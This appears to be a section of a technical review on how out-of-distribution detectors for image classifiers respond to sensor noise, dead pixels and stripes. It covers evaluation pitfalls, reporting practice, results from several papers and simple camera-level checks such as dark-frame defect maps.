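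Resizing can leave similar traces. *Out of Distribution Detection via Neural Network Anchoring* (2022) shrank the same LSUN photographs with several methods. Existing detectors had unusually low error rates with nearest-neighbour resizing, which copies single pixels instead of averaging them. *CSI* (2020) reports results on rebuilt versions of two resized outlier datasets alongside the originals. One way to check for this problem is to resize the clean test images with each method while keeping the threshold fixed. The share flagged should stay close to 5%.

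Sometimes the trace is visible. *Hyperparameter-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Softmax of Scaled Cosine Similarity* (2019) found a black frame two pixels wide around the images in two widely used outlier datasets and made corrected versions. A detector of dead rows and columns could score very well on the uncorrected images by recognising only the frame. Looking at a few dozen files at full size is a quick way to check for such flaws.

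Training augmentation can also distort the results. In the 2019 noise experiments, which added noise in memory, training on Gaussian noise raised the classifier's average accuracy from 40% to 67.5% on Gaussian noise, from 39% to 67.5% on shot noise and from 38% to 66% on impulse noise. So augmentation can affect results even on corruptions that were not used in training, at least within the noise group.

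Noise in the classifier's training images may make noisy test images look normal to the detector and lower the true-positive rate, while noise among the detector's training outliers may raise it. An unusually high or low rate for noise alone is a reason to check the training data for similar noise. The control is to retrain without the overlapping augmentation, reset the threshold on clean images, and repeat the test. If retraining is impractical, the report should at least list the results for the overlapping noise separately.

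Batch statistics can also reveal a corruption. Some networks, especially those that adapt after deployment, normalise each image using the mean and variance of its batch. If every image in a batch has the same noise, these statistics carry information about the noise that no single image provides, and the results change with batch size or order. One test is to score the same image alone, among clean images and among corrupted images. The three scores should agree apart from rounding differences. If the detector is meant to use whole batches, the test batches should have the same mix and order of images as the camera produces in use.

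### What to report

A report on a detector's true-positive rates should contain:

- the target, and which images count as positives;
- the classifier, its training data and augmentations, and its accuracy on clean images and at every severity level;
- the detector, its settings, and the images and corruptions used to tune them;
- how the photographs were divided, and which corruption groups were held out;
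- the chosen false-alarm rate, the number of clean images behind the threshold, the threshold itself, and the false-alarm rate on the clean test images;
- the corruption code and its version, the constants for each level, the image size at which the corruption was applied, and the resizing method and file format;
- for pixel faults, the number of fault patterns, the number of defects in each, and whether positions stayed fixed;
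- the true-positive rate for each corruption type and level, with a confidence interval and the unit of resampling;
- the AUROC for each type and level, as a supplement;
- for video, the frame rate, the voting rule, the hours of clean recording and the false alarms per hour;
- the results of the control tests for compression, resizing, augmentation and batch statistics.

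## How detectors respond to noise and pixel faults

Noise and other damage can make a photograph score as either less or more normal than the clean original, depending on the OOD detector, the classifier and the scene. In the largest comparison below, detectors that use a network's intermediate layers caught severely damaged images far more often than those that use only its final outputs. None of these tests included a plain measurement of image noise, so it is unclear how often a learned detector does better than a simple check of the camera.

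### Detectors that use the classifier's outputs

Softmax confidence, ODIN and the energy score all start from the logits, but the same change in the logits can move the three scores in different directions. At a high temperature T, ODIN's confidence for K classes is approximately

1/K + (top logit − average logit) / (K·T)

so apart from the small shift it applies to the pixels, ODIN ranks images by how far the top logit lies above the average. The table shows what could happen to an image with logits of 4, 2 and 1. All three scores are higher for more familiar images.

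| Effect of the noise | Logits | Softmax confidence | Energy score | Top logit minus average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4, 2, 1 | 84% | 4.17 | 1.67 |
| All logits halve | 2, 1, 0.5 | 63% | 2.46 | 0.83 |
| All logits rise by 2 | 6, 4, 3 | 84% | 6.17 | 1.67 |
| The top logit rises by 2 | 6, 2, 1 | 98% | 6.02 | 3.00 |
| A wrong class gains 4 | 4, 2, 5 | 71% | 5.35 | 1.33 |

If noise hides the object and weakens all the logits, all three scores fall, as they should. If noise raises all the logits equally, only the energy score rises, which makes the image look more familiar. Noise that resembles the texture of the predicted class can raise all three scores. In the last row, the prediction changes to a wrong class. Softmax confidence and ODIN's score fall, but the energy score rises.

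Peng, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Halt the Hallucination*, describe how noise could raise the energy score. Fine grain and sharp edges produce strong responses in the middle layers of a network, which lengthen the feature vector *z*. If every logit equals α times the length of *z*, the energy score for C classes is

α · ‖z‖ + log C

and a longer vector always looks more familiar. But with the same α for every class, the classifier couldn't tell the classes apart. The derivation therefore shows that this error is possible, without showing how often it happens in a real network.

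### Detectors that use features

The effect of noise on the Mahalanobis detector depends on which direction the noise moves the feature vector. Suppose the vector lies 3 units from the nearest class average and noise moves it by 2 units. The distance grows to about 3.6 if the movement is at right angles to the line between the vector and the average, but shrinks to 1 if the movement is straight towards the average, which makes the noisy image look more typical of its class than the clean one. Random movements usually increase the distance, but noise that weakens many features at once can reduce it.

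The detector also weights directions differently. It divides movement in each direction by the standard deviation of the training features, so one unit counts as 10 where the standard deviation is 0.1 and as 0.5 where it is 2. Noise therefore stands out most when it changes features that hardly varied during training. Adding noisy images to the training set makes those features vary more, so the same noise counts for less.

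The common nearest-neighbour detector first scales every feature vector to length one, so it is unaffected by noise that only changes the vector's length. Noise can also move an image's feature vector away from its own class and close to that of a training image from another class. The detector then accepts the image even though the classifier gets it wrong.

If noise has a 1% chance of pushing each of 100 units out of its training range, and the units behave independently, an activation-range monitor flags 63% of the noisy images. It misses noise that moves the units towards the middle of their ranges.

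GRAM, another detector that uses intermediate layers, measures how strongly pairs of channels respond together. A channel is the map of responses from one filter. For each pair, GRAM multiplies the two maps position by position, sums the products and compares the total with the range seen in training. When it pairs a channel with itself, the products are squares, so positive and negative noise can't cancel out. Independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 in a 32×32 map adds about 10 to the total on average, regardless of what the image shows.

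Isolated pixel faults are harder to detect from a network's last layers. For a 224×224-pixel image, ResNet-50 averages its final feature map over 7×7 positions. If a bad pixel changes the response at only one of them, averaging divides the change by 49. A detector that uses earlier layers, or the largest response instead of the average, retains more of the change.

### Reconstruction errors and large vision models

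A network trained to reproduce clean images usually fails to reproduce independent noise, so noise increases the reconstruction error. But the error also depends on the scene. Suppose the mean squared error is 0.001 for a clean picture of a plain wall and 0.010 for a clean picture of a busy street. Gaussian noise with σ = 0.08 adds about 0.0064 if the network reproduces none of it. The noisy wall has an error of about 0.0074, which is below that of the clean street, so a threshold that accepts the clean street also accepts the noisy wall.

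One bad pixel hardly affects the mean squared error. A white pixel on a black 224×224 image adds at most 0.00002 to it, although the error at that pixel is close to the maximum. The largest local error is therefore a better score for pixel faults than the average.

The average cosine similarity that Keser and colleagues compute from the features of a large vision model can also move the wrong way. It equals

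u · (u₁ + u₂ + … + uₙ) / n

where *u* is the new image's feature vector scaled to length one, and u₁ to uₙ are the scaled training vectors. The formula reduces the whole training set to one average vector, so an image can get a high score without resembling any particular training image.

Suppose half the training images point 40° to the left of the average direction and half 40° to the right. An image from one group has a similarity of 1 with its own group and 0.17 with the other, for an average of 0.59. If noise removes the features that distinguish the groups and moves the image to the average direction, its similarity with both becomes 0.77. Measured by average similarity, the damaged image is then more familiar than any training image. A density model with a separate peak for each group could avoid this error.

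Keser and colleagues found that features from large vision models detected shifts in driving scenes better than more specialised methods did. Rejecting the least familiar-looking images also improved a segmentation network's results on the rest. The covariate shifts included fog, rain and lens flare, applied to ordinary street scenes. Because these effects cover large parts of an image, detecting them is only weak evidence that a method can detect sensor grain, and no evidence that it can detect isolated bad pixels.

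### Salt-and-pepper noise in a Bayesian network

The weights of a Bayesian neural network are random variables with learned distributions. Running one image through the network with many draws of the weights gives a range of answers. The standard deviation of these answers, called epistemic uncertainty, can act as an OOD score.

Ancell, Bennett and colleagues (2022), in *An out-of-distribution discriminator based on Bayesian neural network epistemic uncertainty*, tested this score on computer-generated greyscale images of 40×40 pixels. Half contained a bright spot on a noisy background and half contained only the background. The network learned from 10,000 images to estimate the spot's brightness. Ancell and colleagues then changed randomly chosen pixels to black or white in images of the same kind, so the test used familiar content.

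A single layer shows why this corruption can increase the uncertainty. Suppose a unit multiplies each pixel value xᵢ by a weight and adds up the results. If the weights vary independently with standard deviation *s*, the output has a standard deviation of

s · √(x₁² + x₂² + … + xₙ²)

For 1,600 pixels with a brightness of 0.1, this is 4*s*. If 80 pixels turn white and 80 turn black, it rises to 9.7*s*. If all 160 of those pixels turn black instead, it falls to 3.8*s*, and the damaged image looks slightly more familiar than the original. Real networks are more complicated. In the experiment, the brightest images had fairly low uncertainty despite their high pixel values, because many of them looked alike.

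Ancell and colleagues set the detector's threshold to flag 5% of clean validation images. The detector flagged more of the damaged images as the share of corrupted pixels increased. Its detection rate was similar to that of a generative adversarial network's discriminator, which learns to tell real training images from artificial ones. The two methods differed mainly when noise covered 5% to 30% of the pixels. All rates were averages over five networks with different random starting values.

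Detection also improved with more training images and longer training. The Bayesian network has a practical advantage over the discriminator because it provides both the prediction and the OOD score.

Even 5% corruption means 80 bad pixels in such a small image, so the experiment resembles impulse noise more than an ageing sensor. Ancell and colleagues separately varied the strength of the background noise in the image generator, and the epistemic uncertainty stayed roughly constant. This uncertainty may therefore respond to an unfamiliar type of noise without measuring how noisy an image is.

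### Three monitors on 79 datasets

Among these tests, those by Ferreira and colleagues cover the widest range of shifts. They tested three monitors with LeNet, a small convolutional network, on 79 datasets covering new classes, noise, anomalies, other image changes and adversarial attacks. In the noise tests, the damaged images showed known classes. The researchers found no statistically significant difference between the monitors and concluded that none was more accurate than random decisions.

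This is a useful warning, but the conclusion covers all five categories together. A monitor could detect noise well and still look poor overall because it fails on new classes. Some poor results may also come from the failure of ODIN's threshold, described in the previous section, rather than from how ODIN ranks the images.

Precision, the share of positive decisions that are correct, can help readers recognise a monitor that always makes the same decision. If the monitor labels every image positive, its precision equals the share of positive images in the test, so a precision of 0.14 would mean only that 14% of the images were positive. Without the number of images in each group, a reader can't tell whether "positive" meant damaged or ordinary.

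### Adding corruption to new classes

Corrupting an image of a new class does not always make it easier to reject. In *A Critical Evaluation of Open-World Machine Learning*, Song, Sehwag and colleagues (2020) applied 22 types of corruption to images that a CIFAR-10 detector should reject even when uncorrupted. They tested ODIN and the Mahalanobis detector with thresholds that accepted 95% of ordinary CIFAR-10 images.

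Both detectors improved under some corruptions and worsened under others. Without corruption, the Mahalanobis detector missed 10.8% of photographs from VOC12, a collection of everyday scenes, and 7.3% of those from ImageNet. Blur and geometric changes raised these rates about fivefold, to roughly 54% and 37%. The same corruptions modestly reduced the miss rate for handwritten digits and a set of internet photographs.

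One possible explanation is that blur removes fine detail that had set the large photographs apart from CIFAR-10 images. Song and colleagues corrupted only new-class images, so their test doesn't measure how many false alarms noise causes on known classes. A detector that gets better at rejecting noisy images of a new class, such as bicycles, may also reject more noisy images of a known class, such as dogs.

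The tests also included 1,000 images of pure Gaussian noise and 1,000 of pure uniform noise. The table gives the percentage of these images that each detector missed, with Gaussian noise first. Network Agnostophobia and Outlier Exposure both train the classifier to be uncertain about extra, unfamiliar images. The last column shows results for adversarial training, in which a network learns from images altered to fool it.

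| Detector | Wide ResNet | DenseNet | Wide ResNet with adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| ODIN | 13.3 / 12.1 | 9.9 / 53.3 | 99.9 / 100 |
| Network Agnostophobia | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |
| Mahalanobis | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |
| Outlier Exposure | 0 / 0 | 99.5 / 85.7 | 93.7 / 99.9 |

Outlier Exposure rejected every Gaussian noise image with one network and almost none with the other. ODIN failed completely on both kinds of noise when Song and colleagues trained the Wide ResNet on Tiny ImageNet instead of CIFAR-10. A claim that a method detects noise therefore needs to include the network and the training data.

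The Mahalanobis detector rejected all the pure noise but missed 76.5% of the uncorrupted internet photographs. Perfect results on pure noise therefore do not reliably predict how well a detector will reject even ordinary unfamiliar images.

### Noise in an industrial sorting test

*ICONIC-444* (Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger, 2026) is a dataset of more than 3.1 million images in 444 classes. It shows small objects such as nuts, seeds, pasta and stones falling past an industrial camera. To test the effect of noise, Krumpl et al. used a ResNet-18 that distinguishes seven almond-related classes and added Gaussian noise with σ = 0.01, 0.02, 0.03, 0.05 and 0.1.

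Stronger noise generally made the 22 detectors worse at separating almonds from other objects. The exception was the nearest-neighbour detector, which became better at rejecting non-food objects, photographs from unrelated datasets and artificial images at the two strongest noise settings. It did not improve on other foods, which look more like almonds. Krumpl and colleagues suggest that noise may add cues that help separate the unfamiliar images.

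That explanation depends on which images were noisy, which is unclear from the description of the test. If only the unfamiliar images had noise, the detector could have improved just by recognising the noise. If the almond images were noisy too, the noise must have affected the unfamiliar images differently, which would be a more interesting result.

The noise was also mild compared with ImageNet-C. Four of the five settings were below its mildest level (σ = 0.08), and the strongest was between its first and second levels. Testing whether the nearest-neighbour detector keeps improving would require stronger noise.

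Krumpl and colleagues also made 25 types of artificial image to imitate camera failures, corrupted data and transmission errors. The types include black and white frames, stripes, pure noise and photographs with exchanged colour channels. The table gives the percentage of these images that each detector missed, averaged over four classification tasks and two networks. One column uses a threshold that rejects 5% of the ordinary images, and the other uses a threshold that rejects 1%.

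| Detector | Missed at 5% false alarms | Missed at 1% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| GRAM | 0.4% | 2.4% |
| Nearest neighbour | 20.3% | 35.1% |
| Mahalanobis | 23.7% | 32.5% |
| ODIN | 29.0% | 39.5% |
| Energy | 53.8% | 68.9% |
| Softmax confidence | 62.4% | 79.7% |

GRAM's large lead is consistent with how noise and stripes accumulate in its totals. But the averages combine easy and difficult types, so they don't show how well any detector handles stripes alone. The controlled setting probably helps too. All the ordinary images show one object on the same blue background, so a different background is easier to recognise than it would be on a road. Krumpl and colleagues found that different methods did best on this dataset than on ImageNet.

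How a network is trained also affects detection. With a small ConvNeXt network trained only on almonds, softmax confidence missed 85% of the artificial images. Pre-training the network on ImageNet reduced this to 36%. The nearest-neighbour detector's miss rate fell from 42% to 25%, while GRAM's hardly changed, going from 0% to 0.8%.

Detectors built on large vision models can also fail. Krumpl and colleagues tested MCM, which compares an image's CLIP features with text descriptions of the known classes. It missed 99.4% of the artificial images, and its AUROC was only 9.6%, meaning that it scored the artificial image as more familiar than a real almond in about nine out of ten comparisons. CLIP could barely distinguish the almond classes, with 34.7% accuracy even after the researchers improved its text descriptions. The failure therefore concerns an unusual industrial task, and CLIP might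 do better on street scenes.

### A detector for dead pixels and stripes

Peng and colleagues built a detector called CER (cascaded early rejection) that first looks for unusual fine detail and only then checks whether an image resembles a known class. An image that fails the first check never reaches the deeper layers. The first check works as follows:

1. Take the response maps from an early stage of the network.
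2. Apply a Laplacian filter to each map, which compares every value with its neighbours and responds strongly to sudden changes.
3. Average the size of the filter's response over each map.
4. Average the logarithms of the strongest maps to get a score.
5. Reject the image if the score lies outside the range for normal training images.

The second check compares the direction of the feature vector with typical directions for the known classes. It ignores the vector's length, so it avoids the problem with the energy score described earlier.

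A common Laplacian filter multiplies the central value by −4 and adds the values of its four direct neighbours, which gives zero on a plain grey image. The following calculation applies this filter directly to a 32×32 image with a brightness of 0.5 and ignores the borders. CER uses the network's response maps instead, so the figures only illustrate how strongly different faults affect such a filter.

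| Fault | Average size of the response |
|---|---|
| Gaussian noise, σ = 0.04 | 0.14 |
| One dead pixel | 0.004 |
| Five separate dead pixels | 0.02 |
| One dead column | 0.06 |

A column has about 16 times the effect of a single pixel. Noise in every pixel has a larger effect than either, even at σ = 0.04, the mildest setting in CIFAR-10-C.

The filter can also give a faulty image a normal score. Clean pictures of a smooth sky have little fine detail, so mild noise could move their score from the low end of the normal range to the middle. Blur and noise can also cancel each other out, because blur removes fine detail and noise adds it. Checking for both unusually low and unusually high scores helps detect either fault alone, but not both when they cancel out.

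### The 3.30% result

In the main test of sensor faults, Peng and colleagues added dead pixels and stripes to the CIFAR-100 test images, all of which show known classes. The detector's task, called the corruption target, was to separate damaged images from clean ones. FPR95 here is the share of damaged images that the detector wrongly accepted at a 5% false-alarm rate. PALM, the closest competitor, is a distance-based method that describes each class with several typical feature vectors.

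| Detector | FPR95 | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| CER | 3.30% | 99.22% |
| PALM | 25.60% | 95.57% |
| Energy | 40.13% | 92.72% |
| Nearest neighbour | 41.74% | 93.16% |
| Softmax confidence | 61.78% | 86.52% |
| CIDER | 70.96% | 89.41% |
| ODIN | 82.12% | 67.48% |

Out of 10,000 damaged images, CER would miss about 330 and the energy score about 4,000. The paper doesn't give the share of dead pixels or the strength of the stripes, so nobody can relate CER's 3.30% miss rate to a real camera or repeat the test exactly. If the stripes were strong, they could account for most of the result, because they affect a Laplacian filter much more than a few dead pixels do.

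The choice of competitors also favours CER. Most of them use the later layers of a network to detect new classes, while CER's first check measures the kind of fine detail that the faults introduce. A plain Laplacian filter on the input image would have been a more informative comparison. Results for CER's first check alone would also show whether the second check helps with sensor faults.

CER's advantage was smaller under other kinds of damage. For simulated fog and poor light, CER missed 5.8% of the images and PALM missed 8.1%, but PALM had a slightly higher AUROC. For transmission errors, CER missed 28.3% and PALM missed 61.3%.

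The paper's averages for PALM over the three kinds of damage are also wrong. The printed average FPR95 is 48.45%, but the three printed values average 31.7%. PALM's average AUROC should be 94.0%, not 84.3%. CER's averages are correct, at 12.5% FPR95 and 96.0% AUROC, so CER still performs better than PALM, but by much less than the printed averages suggest.

Peng and colleagues also report that adding CER to other detectors reduced computation by 18–32%. The reduction comes from images that leave the network early, so it depends on how many unusual images the test contains. It would be much smaller with a healthy camera, because most of the images would be normal and pass through all the layers.

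The paper doesn't report how many of the rejected images the classifier still got right, so the test doesn't cover the error target.

### Checking the camera directly

An engineer can look for sensor faults without a classifier or an OOD detector. The simplest check estimates noise by comparing each pixel with its neighbours. One filter for this multiplies the central pixel by 4, the four direct neighbours by −2 and the four diagonal neighbours by 1, then adds the results. It gives zero wherever the brightness is constant or changes evenly. If the noise is independent across pixels and has standard deviation σ, the filter's output has standard deviation 6σ, because the squares of its nine weights add up to 36.

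This leads to an estimate of the noise:

σ ≈ median size of the response / 4.05

The median limits the effect of edges, because they usually cover less than half the image. Grass or gravel can still look like noise, so it helps to use only the smoothest parts of the image. Isolated bad pixels also have almost no effect on the median, because each affects only nine filter positions. A check that detects noise across the whole image can therefore miss pixel faults completely.

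This filter also misses a dead column that runs through the whole picture, because it gives zero along a straight vertical or horizontal line. The Laplacian filter does respond to such a column. A separate check can compare each column's average brightness with that of its neighbours. Averaging over 3,456 rows reduces independent noise by a factor of about 59, so even a faint column stands out on a plain scene.

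A noise estimate is more useful when the camera settings are known. For the example sensor used earlier, the expected noise at half of full scale is about 2.4%. A measured value of 5% at the same ISO would suggest a fault, but it might be normal at a much higher ISO. An OOD detector that receives only the finished picture has no access to the ISO setting, so it may flag both cases or neither. Comparing measured noise with expected noise works best on raw data, because the camera's own noise reduction can hide the fault.

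A map made from dark frames gives more specific information about pixel faults than an OOD score does. The engineer covers the lens, takes several pictures and looks for pixels whose average value is unusually high. The threshold has to be strict because a sensor has so many pixels. With normally distributed noise, 17.9 million good pixels would produce the following numbers of false detections.

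| Threshold, in standard deviations | Expected false detections |
|---|---|
| 4 | 567 |
| 5 | 5 |
| 6 | 0.02 |

Averaging 16 pictures divides the random noise by four but leaves a constant fault unchanged. A hot pixel 1.5 standard deviations above normal in one picture is therefore six standard deviations above normal in the average. Real read noise has more extreme values than a normal distribution, so the engineer should check the threshold on a camera known to be good.

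The dark frames need to be taken at a similar temperature, exposure time and ISO to the pictures the camera takes in use. Finding dead pixels requires a second set of frames, taken of an evenly lit surface. The two sets give the number and position of the faults, which a maintenance team can use directly.

A camera that is already installed may not have a lens cap. The monitor can instead record how much each pixel differs from its neighbours and average that difference over many scenes. If the scene makes the difference vary with a standard deviation of 0.1, a constant fault of 0.05 needs about 144 independent scenes to stand out by six standard deviations:

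(6 × 0.1 / 0.05)² = 144

Five seconds of video at 30 frames a second doesn't provide enough different scenes, because neighbouring frames look almost the same. A moving camera might collect enough in minutes, but a fixed one might need days, and it might never be possible to tell a fault from a small permanent object.

### When a learned detector is worth adding

A fair comparison would run a learned detector and a simple check on the same damaged images, both set to the same false-alarm rate. If the goal is to detect the corruption itself, a noise estimate is a strong candidate for checking general grain, and a defect map for fixed pixel faults. Both checks can use the full-resolution image, before shrinking hides isolated bad pixels.

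The learned detector is more useful under the error target. Two pictures can contain the same amount of noise, but the classifier may recognise a large dog in one and miss a distant cyclist in the other. A noise estimate gives both pictures the same score. Softmax confidence or a feature distance can differ between them, though the examples above show that these scores may rank pictures in the wrong order.

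A noise check is almost useless for detecting new classes in clean images. An operator could still use it to see when the camera is operating outside the conditions in which the detector was tested.

Running both detectors raises the false alarm rate. If each independently flags 5% of clean images, together they flag 9.75%. Setting each to 2.5% lowers the total to about 4.9%, but each then catches fewer faults. This loss is small if the two alarms lead to different actions. A defect map can be used to schedule repairs without rejecting any images, so the detector used to decide whether to trust the classifier can keep the full 5% false alarm rate.
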